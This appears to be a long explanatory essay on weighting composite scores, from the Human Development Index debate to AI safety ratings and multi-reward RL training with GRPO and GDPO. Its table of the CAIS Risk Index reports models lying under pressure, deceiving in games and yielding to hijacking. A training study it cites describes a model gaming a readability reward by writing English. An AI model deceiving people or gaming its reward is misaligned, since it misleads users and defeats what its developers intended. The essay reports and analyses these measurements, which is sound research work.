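The more criteria a group has, the less each one counts on average. Risk identification has only nine, so a typical criterion there has more than twice the weight of one in governance. The weights within groups widen the gap. Covering the risks known from the literature counts for 5% of the total, while having an executive risk officer counts for 0.8%. A commitment not to interfere with evaluation findings counts for less than 0.2%, and all twelve companies scored zero on it.

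Counting all 65 criteria equally would be no more neutral. Risk identification would fall to 14% of the total and risk treatment would rise to 32%, only because the raters had split treatment into more questions. Weighting each company's existing group scores by the number of criteria in each group would move Microsoft above Google DeepMind and NVIDIA above xAI. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would grow from one point to about three.

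Grouping protects the total from this kind of inflation. If the raters added ten more questions about governance, governance would still count for a quarter. But someone has to choose the groups. If audit became a fifth group instead of part of governance, audit and governance together would count for 40%.

Stelling and colleagues set the weights within groups by their own judgement of what matters for managing risk. They publish every weight and explain every score, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the totals. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

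What Stelling and colleagues chose to measure probably affected some results more than their weights did. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. They attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments in the frameworks. Other ratings also count evidence such as safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models.

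### Four ways to set weights

*Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) sorts the methods of setting weights into data-driven, normative and hybrid approaches. The methods below cover most of what builders do in practice.

Equal weights are the most common choice. They are easy to explain, and they make sense when nobody can justify giving one component more weight. They also make it harder for a builder to favour a particular country or company by adjusting the weights. The main objection is that equal weighting is also a judgement, which depends on how the builder has divided up the subject.

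Principal component analysis derives weights from the correlations in the data. It finds the weighted combination of components that varies most between units, so that a single number preserves as much of their differences as possible. This appeals to researchers who distrust opinions about what matters, because the method doesn't require any. *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) describes weights as particularly arbitrary when they rest on the views of researchers or survey respondents.

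In the dean's example, however, the method would give teaching and administration equal weights and publications a weight of zero, because publications are unrelated to the other two measures. That is no reason to think research unimportant. Paruolo and colleagues object more generally that such weights do not reflect what the index is meant to value and are hard to explain. They note that the builders of a well-known index of product market regulation gave up the method for a simpler one.

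A third approach, "benefit of the doubt", gives each unit the weights that make its total as high as possible, provided that no unit would score above 1 with those weights. Economists developed the method to compare countries whose governments have different priorities. A country that chose to spend on health instead of growth can have its health results count for more.

The method gives Cohere only 0.29 when applied to the twelve safety frameworks. Cohere's best option is to put all the weight on risk treatment, where it scored 12% and Anthropic 41%, so it cannot blame the weights for its last place. But Meta gets 0.96 by putting all the weight on risk analysis, where it scored 27% and OpenAI, the leader, 28%. Meta's 15% for governance then has no effect on its score. Builders can limit this by setting a minimum weight for every component, but then they again have to decide what matters.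 The method seems a poor choice for a safety score without strict minimums, because a company shouldn't be able to choose which dangers count.

The last approach is to ask experts. In a budget allocation exercise, each expert divides 100 tokens among the components, and the builder averages the results to get the weights. The experts can be people who know the subject well, and readers can see where the weights came from. But experts allocate tokens by importance, while a weighted sum uses the averages as exchange rates between components. An expert who gives 60 tokens to jailbreak resistance and 40 to refusals has probably not considered whether a two-point gain on jailbreak resistance makes up for a three-point loss on refusals.

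It is better to ask people about trade-offs directly. In conjoint analysis, a method from market research, people choose between whole profiles, and a statistical model uses their choices to estimate how much of one component they would give up for another. For example, someone might choose between a model that resists 90% of jailbreaks but wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests, and one that resists 80% but wrongly refuses 2%. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) notes that weights derived from people's trade-offs have a firm basis in economic theory but need a lot of data.

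Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes using conjoint analysis to weight AI benchmarks. The proposal is theoretical, and one step looks wrong. Waggoner measures how much a person cares about a test by adding up the values the person attaches to all of its possible results. Analysts often centre those values on zero, which makes the sum zero for every test. The usual measure is the difference in value between the best and worst results.

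Waggoner's formula also has a weight for each group of people. Suppose developers would give privacy 20% of the total and patients would give it 60%. Privacy then gets 40% if both groups count equally, and 30% if developers count three times as much as patients. So the survey shows what each group wants, but not how much each group's wishes should count.

Choosing weights is a question about values. In an earlier version of their survey, Decancq and Lugo argue that weights express a judgement about what well-being is. They ask index builders to make the weights explicit enough for the public to examine, set them with the resulting trade-offs in mind, and respect people's own preferences. The point goes back to David Hume, who argued that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be the case. So a correlation between two safety tests, which is a fact about the models tested, can't show how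 much privacy is worth.

Data-driven methods are still useful. A builder can use main effects to find that a component meant to count for a quarter of the score barely affects the ranking, but the builder has to decide whether that needs correcting.

### Parts of a concept and symptoms of a hidden quantity

Correlations are a sound basis for weights in one kind of composite. Psychologists call a measurement reflective when one hidden quantity causes all the results. For example, the readings of five thermometers in one room rise and fall together because the temperature affects all of them. A thermometer whose readings don't match the other four is probably faulty, so it makes sense to give it less weight. Removing one good thermometer changes little.

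A measurement is formative when its components together make up the concept. The HDI is formative because UNDP defines human development by health, schooling and income, rather than treating them as effects of some underlying "development" that it is trying to detect. Dropping health would change what the index measures. Formative components need not be correlated, so a low correlation is no sign that one of them is faulty.

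The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses S-shaped curves to place old and new AI models on one scale, treats benchmarks as reflective. Nobody sets a weight for each test. A small rise in a model's ability changes its expected score on a test by

a × p × (1 − p)

times that rise, where a is the test's steepness and p is the expected score. At an expected score of 50%, this comes to 0.25a. At 98% it is about 0.02a, so the score barely changes and reveals little about the model's ability. A test therefore matters most for models that find it neither trivial nor impossible, and its influence differs from one model to another. Steepness depends on how closely results on the test follow the ability that the other tests indicate.

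This is reasonable if one general ability underlies most benchmark results, as the index assumes. For safety, the same procedure could go badly wrong. Suppose stronger models leaked private data more often than weaker ones but did better on every other safety test. A fit based on one hidden quantity would give the privacy test little weight as a measure of safety, or even count leaks in a model's favour, when a safety rater should treat the result as an important finding.

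Most safety scores are formative in this sense. A model that refuses to help with weapons may still leak data or deceive its users, and a buyer cares about each of these separately. But parts of a safety score can be reflective. If a rater uses five sets of jailbreaks that all measure the same resistance, correlations between the results can reasonably help set the weights of those five, but how much jailbreak resistance should count relative to privacy is still a question of values.

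### Components that repeat one another

In 1991, a year after the HDI appeared, the economist Mark McGillivray called it redundant. He argued that its scores were so closely correlated with its own components and with income per head that readers could learn little more from the index than from one of those figures alone.

The 2009 results partly support McGillivray, since income accounted for 84% of the variance in HDI scores. But the remaining 16% still means that a country's HDI typically differed from the level its income predicted by 0.4 of a standard deviation (the square root of 0.16). Some countries, such as Guyana and Sri Lanka, differ far more. His objection is strong against using the HDI as a rough guide to which countries are better off, but much weaker against using it to find countries that do unusually well or badly for their income.

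Richard Ren and colleagues raised a similar problem for AI in *Safetywashing* (2024). They derived a general capability score from models' results on ordinary benchmarks and compared it with the same models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so a developer could report progress on safety only by training a more capable model. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers models from 2024 and earlier, and its correlations may not hold for today's models.

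Redundant tests also reduce the influence of the others in an average. Suppose a safety score gives equal weight to four tests with equal spreads. Three of them track capability and have correlations of 0.7 with one another, while the fourth, on privacy, is unrelated to them. The privacy test then has an effective weight of 12%, not 25%, and each of the others has 29%. Principal component analysis would make this worse by giving privacy no weight.

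A rater can check for the problem by predicting each model's safety score from a capability index and reporting the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose a strong model is predicted to score 88 but scores 84, and a weaker one is predicted to score 70 but scores 78. The weaker model did 8 points better than predicted and the stronger one 4 points worse, which suggests that the weaker model's developer achieved more through safety work. Someone choosing between them should still prefer the model that scored 84, if the tests cover the risks that matter to them.

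## What did economists find wrong with the trade-offs inside the HDI?

In a weighted sum, the weights alone determine the exchange rate between two components. Under the HDI's geometric mean, the rate also depends on a country's own scores, so it varies between countries. UNDP switched to the geometric mean in 2010 to correct a fault critics had complained about for years. Martin Ravallion, who then directed research at the World Bank, calculated the exchange rates in the new formula and found that they implied a very low monetary value for a year of life in poor countries.

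### The fault in the old formula

Under the old arithmetic mean, a country could make up for a loss of 0.1 on health with a gain of 0.1 on income, whether its people lived to 80 or died at 45. Critics including Sagar and Najam objected to this. Francisco Rodríguez, who was head of research at the UNDP office that produces the HDI, illustrated the problem with an HIV epidemic in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). A country whose health has just collapsed ought to give health more emphasis than it did before, but under the arithmetic mean an extra year of life adds exactly as much to its score after the epidemic as it did earlier.

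The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, the generalised mean. For normalised components I₁, I₂ and so on, with weights that add up to 1, the formula is

M = (w₁I₁^p + w₂I₂^p + … + wₙIₙ^p)^(1/p)

The number p controls substitutability. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It is undefined at p = 0, but approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest component.

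The exchange rate has a name in economics, the marginal rate of substitution. It is the amount of one component needed to offset a one-unit loss in another with the total unchanged. A small rise in component j raises the generalised mean in proportion to wⱼIⱼ^(p−1). Dividing this by the same expression for component k gives the amount of k that makes up for each unit lost in j:

marginal rate of substitution = (wⱼ/wₖ) × (Iₖ/Iⱼ)^(1−p)

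When p is 1, the second bracket is raised to the power zero, so the trade-off depends only on the weights. When p is lower, offsetting a loss in a component that is already low requires larger gains in the others.

This table uses two profiles, each with three equally weighted components. One is lopsided, with components of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, and the other has 0.6 on all three. The last column shows how much one of the lopsided profile's strong components would have to rise to offset each unit of a small loss in its weak one.

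| Rule | p | Lopsided profile | Even profile | Gain needed per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1 |
| In between | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 3.1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.60 | No gain is enough |

The lopsided profile scores higher on the arithmetic mean and lower on the others. The two profiles tie when p is about 0.64. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one value of p, so an index builder who picks an aggregation rule is deciding how badly a country may do on one component before its strengths stop making up for it.

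### Fifty-one cents for a year of life

Ravallion expressed the new formula's trade-offs in money by calculating how much extra income per person would keep a country's HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011), his article for a general audience, gives a figure of $0.51 a year for Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the 2010 report. If Zimbabwe's government adopted a policy that raised average income by 52 cents a year but cut life expectancy by one year, the country's HDI would rise. The next lowest figure was $5.51, for Liberia, and in the richest countries it was about $9,000. The highest figure was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

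The income scale and the geometric mean produce this result together. Because UNDP takes the logarithm of income, the price of a year of life under an arithmetic mean is a fixed share of income:

price of a year (arithmetic) = income × ln(highest income / lowest income) / (highest life expectancy − lowest life expectancy)

"Highest" and "lowest" here refer to the goalposts. With the current goalposts, the price is 10.2% of income everywhere, or about $7,000 in Iceland and $18 in a country with Zimbabwe's 2008 income of $176. So the logarithm already makes the price 460 times higher where income is 460 times higher.

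The geometric mean then multiplies the price by the income component divided by the health component, as the formula for the marginal rate of substitution gives with p = 0. Iceland's two components are almost equal, so its price hardly changes. Zimbabwe's were very different. UNDP had set the lower goalpost for income in 2010 at $163, just below Zimbabwe's $176, so the country's income component was about 0.01 and its health component about 0.43. Multiplying the two effects together cancels the upper goalposts and leaves a simpler formula:

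price of a year (geometric) = income × ln(income / lowest income) / (life expectancy − lowest life expectancy)

For Zimbabwe, where life expectancy is 47, this is 176 × ln(176/163) / (47 − 20) = $0.50, which matches Ravallion's figure apart from rounding. The ratio of 17,000 is the product of a factor of about 37 from the geometric mean and a factor of about 460 from the logarithm.

UNDP wanted a formula that gives most weight to whatever a country lacks most. Nearly every country was further behind on income than on health, measured against the goalposts UNDP chose. Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean therefore lowered the price of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. The price was highest as a share of income, at 16%, in Equatorial Guinea, an oil producer with a fairly high income and short lives. In that case the formula gave health a high weight, as Rodríguez's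 HIV example suggests it should.

Zimbabwe's price also depended heavily on the income floor. With UNDP's current floor of $100, it would have been $3.69 instead of $0.50. Ravallion noted at the time that other bounds would have made the prices less sensitive to the new rule. Under the 2025 formula, Benin's price is about $340, or 9% of its income, and Iceland's is about $7,200, or 10%. These are much less extreme than the highest and lowest prices in 2010, but any country close to the floor would still have a very low price.

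By contrast, Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new formula valued schooling too highly, with an extra year worth many times what it adds to earnings. The current formula also favors schooling in Benin, where education is the lowest component. One more year of average schooling there would offset a fall of more than three years in life expectancy.

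### Does an index of capabilities have prices?

In a December 2010 blog post, the development researchers William Easterly and Laura Freschi discussed Ravallion's figures and argued that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez replied for UNDP.

Rodríguez argued that the critics had misread the ratio of 17,000. The HDI is an index of capabilities, in Sen's sense of what people are able to do and be, not a measure of how satisfied people are (a utility function) or of how well a society is doing overall (a social welfare function). Income counts only because it buys food, clothing, shelter and other things that a dignified life requires. Once people have these, more money adds little. On this reading, the ratio means that a dollar does so little for capabilities in Qatar that it takes a great many dollars to match the contribution of one year of life. It does not mean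 that a year of life in Qatar is worth thousands of years in Zimbabwe.

This answers the objection about the ratio better than the one about the 51 cents. The dollar is a poor yardstick if its usefulness varies so much between countries. But if the HDI measures capabilities, the formula implies that an extra 51 cents a year expanded what Zimbabweans could do and be as much as an extra year of life. That seems no easier to believe than the same claim about welfare.

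Rodríguez also explained more generally that, under imperfect substitutability, a country automatically gains most from improving whatever it has least of. By the HDI's measure, Zimbabwe had almost no income. Whether this justifies the 51 cents depends on what "almost no income" means.

In *An axiomatization of the human development index* (2013), the economist Eduardo Zambrano proved that six assumptions together lead to the 2010 formula and no other. Most are mild, such as the requirement that the index rise when all three dimensions improve. The assumption that matters most here is "subsistence", which means that a country at the lower goalpost on any dimension cannot raise its score through the other two. Zambrano interprets the lower goalposts as levels below which people are not known to be able to survive. A country just above such a level should give up a great deal to move away from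 it.

But $163 was evidently not the edge of survival in that sense, since people in Zimbabwe had a life expectancy of 47 years on a recorded income of $176. UNDP's reason for its current income floor implies that a country can be near the floor partly because official data miss much of what its people consume, such as food that families grow and eat themselves. The formula treats that gap in the data as extreme deprivation, and small changes in recorded income can then outweigh large changes in health.

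The geometric mean does have an advantage, because its trade-offs don't depend on the arbitrary upper goalposts. Under the arithmetic mean, raising the upper goalpost for life expectancy from 85 to 90 would lower the price of a year of life by 7% in every country. Under the geometric mean, the same change would multiply every country's health component by the same number, which affects neither the ranking nor the trade-offs. But UNDP's switch to the geometric mean also made the formula far more sensitive to the lower goalposts, which are arbitrary too.

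### Ravallion's rejoinder

In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion accused Rodríguez of inconsistency. Rodríguez had dismissed the money values as a misreading, yet he defended the new formula because it ended perfect substitution. How far components substitute for one another is a fact about trade-offs, so anyone who cares about substitution has to care about trade-offs. Ravallion added that the trade-off in any composite index is the ratio of two marginal weights, and that users need to know these weights to judge the index.

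He also argued that the low prices came partly from a fall in the weight on life expectancy itself, especially in poor countries, and not only from the way the HDI treats income. On Benin's recent figures, for example, an extra year of life adds 0.0042 to its HDI under the geometric mean but would add 0.0051 under the arithmetic mean with the same goalposts. The geometric mean gives more weight to education instead, because it is Benin's weakest component.

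Rodríguez and Ravallion also disagreed about Africa, but they were measuring different things. Rodríguez calculated that sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. Ravallion compared the scores themselves, holding the data constant, and found a sizeable fall for countries with low HDIs. They can both be right, because a geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The world average therefore fell too, and comparing Africa with it hides part of Africa's fall. Rodríguez was surely right that a formula should be judged by its principles and not by whether a region does well under it.

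Ravallion has the stronger argument on the main point. People use the HDI to judge whether a country has progressed, but sometimes health gets worse while income rises, as in Ravallion's example of a poor country whose health system collapses while its economy grows a little. The marginal rate of substitution between health and income determines whether the HDI then rises or falls. Calling the result a measure of capabilities does not remove the need to defend that rate.

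### An alternative with better trade-offs and worse rankings

Ravallion called Rodríguez's defence a non sequitur because imperfect substitution does not require the geometric mean. He proposed an index that the economist Satya Chakravarty had published in 2003. It raises each component to a power r between 0 and 1, then takes the ordinary average:

score = (I₁^r + I₂^r + I₃^r) / 3

This ranks countries exactly as the generalised mean with p = r does. *A reconsideration of the tradeoffs in the new human development index* (Chakravarty, 2011) showed that an index built directly on imperfect trade-offs also gives the same ranking as the 2003 version. A weak component still counts for more than a strong one, but a component of zero no longer makes the whole score zero.

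Ravallion's version also dropped the logarithm of income, and Rodríguez objected that he gave no moral argument for doing so. The next table separates the two changes by showing the monetary value of a year of life under four rules. All four use UNDP's current goalposts, and Chakravarty's index uses r = 0.5 for illustration.

| Country | HDI rule before 2010 (arithmetic, log income) | Current HDI (geometric, log income) | Chakravarty, plain income | Chakravarty, log income |
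|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 2008 | $18 | $3.70 | $57 | $8 |
| Benin, 2023 | $390 | $340 | $320 | $360 |
| Iceland, 2023 | $7,040 | $7,210 | $1,130 | $7,120 |

Chakravarty's index with plain income raises the implied value of an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe from the HDI's 51 cents to about a third of a year's income. It also lowers the value in Iceland to less than 2% of a year's income, which some people would find as odd as the 51 cents.

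Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings, judged by how well they reflect capabilities. His earlier paper, *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, which he wrote as background research for UNDP, had found that the methods agree on most of the ranking.

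Comparing Guyana and Sri Lanka suggests one reason why the rankings get worse. The two countries tie on the HDI, although Guyana is far richer. Working back from the HDI gives education components of 0.65 for Guyana and 0.72 for Sri Lanka. With plain income and r = 0.5, Chakravarty's index puts Guyana far ahead, at 0.83 to 0.73, which is the kind of result Haq created the HDI to avoid. With the logarithm of income, both countries score 0.88. In this case the damage to the ranking comes from dropping the logarithm, and a builder could keep the logarithm while still choosing a less extreme rule than the geometric mean. The last column of the table shows the resulting prices.

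Zambrano proposes dropping the assumptions that cause the odd trade-offs and rankings, then asking the public what the trade-offs should be. Baland, Cassan and Decerf, in *A transparent index of well being accounting for mortality*, start from a much weaker judgement, that being poor is no worse than being dead. They find that this alone settles about a third of the comparisons in which poverty and mortality give opposite rankings. The rest require a judgement about how much weight to give poverty relative to early death.

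### Ravallion's test on an AI risk score

Any composite score can be tested the same way, by calculating the exchange rate between two components and asking whether anyone would defend it. The Center for AI Safety publishes a Risk Index for AI models, which averages six hazard tests with equal weights on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reproduces the component scores as of 15 May 2026. Four of the eight models scored as follows.

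| Test | A high score means that the model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology refusal | Answers hazardous expert-level virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 | 99.5 |
| Agent Red Teaming | Gives in to attempts to misuse or hijack it | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 | 68.0 |
| Miscalibration | Is much more or less confident than its accuracy warrants | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
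| MASK | Lies when put under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 | 53.8 |
| Machiavelli | Deceives others in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| TextQuests Harm | Does needless harm in text adventure games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 18.8 |
| **Risk Index** | | **34.8** | **42.3** | **47.1** | **57.7** |

The index is an arithmetic mean with equal weights, so its marginal rate of substitution is 1 for every pair of tests and every model. One point less on any hazard offsets one point more on any other. If xAI reduced Grok's miscalibration on difficult exam questions from 42.5 to Claude's 28.1, Grok could answer another 14% of the hazardous virology questions and keep its score of 47.1. If Claude Opus 4.7 stopped refusing those questions altogether, its score would rise to 44.4, but it would still rank as the second safest of the eight models.

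A biosecurity expert would be very unlikely to accept either exchange. Someone could defend the rate by arguing that overconfident answers reach millions of people every day, while very few people ask how to work with dangerous viruses. Expected harm does depend on frequency as well as severity. But this defense requires estimates of both, and they would be very unlikely to support a one-for-one rate across all fifteen pairs of tests.

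The problem is common in AI safety testing. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates and ignore how severe a failure would be. A percentage point then looks like the same unit on every test, which makes averaging seem more natural than it is. The HDI combines years of life with dollars, which are visibly different units, so its readers can see that someone had to choose how to convert one into the other.

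CAIS could answer, much as Rodríguez did, that the index measures risky tendencies and isn't meant to estimate harm. Ravallion's reply also applies here, because CAIS used the average to call an earlier Claude model "the safest frontier model", and a ranking by safety depends on how the hazards trade off. GPT-5.5 ranks above Grok 4.3 despite being 40 points worse on virology, because it does much better on misuse and honesty. If virology had more than about 1.7 times the weight of each other test, Grok would rank higher. Many people would probably give it much more weight than that, and for them the published order of these two models is unreliable.

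Even the treatment of missing results involves a trade-off. Qwen3.6 Max, from Alibaba, has no result for Agent Red Teaming, so its score of 56.3 is an average of the other five tests. This is equivalent to assuming it would have scored 56.3 on the missing test, where only Claude and GPT-5.5 did that well. A score above 64.5 on that test would have put Qwen behind Gemini overall.

Switching to the geometric mean would not solve the problem. Applied directly to hazard scores, it would give a model a better overall score for having one hazard close to zero, and Grok's 3.9 on text adventures would be enough to move it ahead of GPT-5.5. The index's builder would first have to subtract each score from 100 so that higher means safer. The seven models with complete results would then stay in the same order, except that the two that never refuse a virology question would tie at zero.

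The trade-offs, however, would become as strange as Zimbabwe's. Gemini scores 0.5 on virology safety and 46.2 on honesty under pressure. Doubling the virology score to 1.0 would make up for halving the honesty score to 23.1, so Gemini could lie far more often and keep the same overall score by refusing one more virology question in every 200. A builder who thinks nothing can make up for helping with biological weapons needs to set a minimum score on the virology test before averaging the rest.

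## How should several rewards be combined when a model is trained on the total?

UNDP can publish a country's HDI once it has combined the components, but a training algorithm must also turn each answer's reward into a signal that makes the answer more or less likely. In GRPO, that signal depends on the other answers to the same prompt and, when there are several rewards, on whether the developer normalises them before or after adding them up.

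### From reward to advantage

GRPO has the model write a group of answers to one prompt, scores them all, and calculates an "advantage" for each:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. PPO, an older method, trained a second network to estimate the expected reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues explain in their survey of these methods, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), that GRPO saves memory by using the group's mean reward instead.

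In the invented mathematics reward, a right answer earned 1.80, a wrong one 0.80 and "I don't know" 1.00. If a group contains one of each, their advantages are 1.13, −0.76 and −0.38. On a harder problem, the group might contain two wrong answers and one "I don't know". The wrong answers then get −0.58 each and "I don't know" gets 1.15. That is slightly more than the right answer got in the first group, although "I don't know" beats the next-best reward by only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the right answer. This happens because the advantage, like any z-score, reflects only the relative sizes of the gaps within a group.

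### What adding first loses

Most developers who use several rewards add them up and then apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, shows the effect of this in the simplest case, with two yes-or-no rewards and two answers. It proposes an alternative, also called GDPO, that normalises each reward separately and then adds the results.

| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO: add, then normalise | GDPO: normalise each, then add |
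|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When GRPO compares an answer with a complete failure, the answer gets the same credit whether it passes both tests or only one. *BalCapRL* (2026), which is about training models to caption images, proves more generally that GRPO treats two sets of rewards identically if they have the same weighted total. Similarly, a reader who sees only an index score of 0.776 cannot tell whether it belongs to Guyana or Sri Lanka.

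Separate normalisation recovers only some of this information. Suppose two of three answers are correct but badly laid out, and the third is wrong but well laid out. Each answer earns a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, although Liu and colleagues write that it would give non-zero advantages here. The advantages for correctness are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and those for layout are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so they sum to zero for each answer.

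Adding first also lets the reward with the widest spread dominate. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had proposed much the same separate normalisation a few months before NVIDIA. They proved that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage under GRPO is

reward's standard deviation / standard deviation of the total

If two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 5 and 1 are added with equal weights, their correlations with the resulting advantage are 0.98 and 0.20, so they account for 96% and 4% of the total's variance. Equal weights produce unequal influence, as they do in composite indices, but in training the imbalance determines what the model learns. Normalising each reward separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

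Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability, whose scores varied more. After GRPO training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred this model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% after training with separate normalisation. GRPO improved the other two models tested on Japanese, but by less than separate normalisation did.

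### The price of equal influence

GDPO gives up a fixed exchange rate between rewards in return for equal influence, and it resets the rate for every prompt.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which 8 are correct and 15 have the right layout. The standard deviation is 0.50 for correctness and 0.24 for layout. If each reward is normalised separately, getting the layout wrong lowers the total about twice as much as getting the answer wrong, although both rewards have a weight of 1. If all 16 answers to the next prompt have the right layout, layout has no effect. The developer's weights therefore no longer set the trade-off between correctness and layout. This may still be a good way to train, since a rare failure is often worth correcting.

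GDPO's final step normalises the summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Some of NVIDIA's training runs failed without this step.

### Tool calling and mathematics

In their first experiment, NVIDIA researchers trained two small Qwen models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the model had called the right tool with the right inputs. The other was 1 if the output followed the required format and 0 if not. They trained each model five times and averaged the results on a public benchmark of tool use.

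| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The GRPO variant without the standard deviation only subtracts the group's mean. In this experiment, the model trained with it never learned the format. The variant looks like a natural fix because it gives a stronger signal for totals of 0 and 2 than for 0 and 1. Other developers had already adopted it for a different reason, to stop GRPO from magnifying small differences.

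Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Another possible cause is the difference in scale. Dividing by a group's standard deviation changes how much that group counts relative to other groups, but not how much format counts relative to correctness within it. Answers can differ by up to 6 points on correctness but only 1 on format, so without the division, groups whose answers differ only in format have little influence on training.

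The mathematics experiment had two rewards that pulled against each other. One paid 1 for a correct answer and the other paid 1 for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Three models trained on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 answers per problem. These are the results on AIME, the one of five test sets on which all three models originally gave the most overlong answers:

| Model | Accuracy: original | GRPO | GDPO | Overlong answers: original | GRPO | GDPO |
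|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but all three models were less accurate on AIME than before training. In the smallest model's training, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO, whose correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps.

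### Where GDPO did not win

The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds for answer length in the mathematics experiment, but not for accuracy. Across three models and five test sets, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The four losses were all under one percentage point and may be noise, but some of the smaller wins may be noise too.

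In a coding experiment with two rewards, GDPO raised the test-case pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rate was 0.7 points higher on one benchmark, level on another and slightly lower on two. GDPO still produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

An independent test gives weaker support. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model on seven rewards and averaged the results over four benchmarks. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion parameters. Their own method did best at every size, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. It does not change the summed reward, so the developer's weights remain the exchange rates, and it divides by a number that depends on the correlations between rewards instead of their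 spreads.

All these models are small by current standards, and the experiments don't show whether the differences persist in the largest models. The case for normalising each reward separately is strongest when the rewards have very different spreads and the developer has no reason to want the one with the widest spread to dominate.

### A lower weight that changes nothing

If a model's answers have become shorter but less accurate, a modest cut to the weight on length may have little effect. NVIDIA kept the 7B model's weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by no more than 0.4 points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model tends to maximise the easier one whatever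 its weight.

Suppose a summed reward gives a model 1 point for a correct answer plus a length reward for staying under a limit. The model solves a problem 50% of the time when it reasons at length and 10% of the time when it stays under the limit. A long attempt earns 0.50 on average. A short one earns 0.10 plus the whole length reward, because the model can always stay under the limit. If the length reward is more than 0.40, short attempts earn more on average even though they solve the problem less often.

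| Weight on length | Long attempt | Short attempt | Short attempt, if only correct answers earn the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Halving the weight leaves the short attempt ahead, so training still favors it. The order reverses somewhere between 0.50 and 0.25. Changing the weight therefore matters mainly when it crosses that threshold. The threshold depends on how much accuracy the model loses by being brief, which differs from problem to problem.

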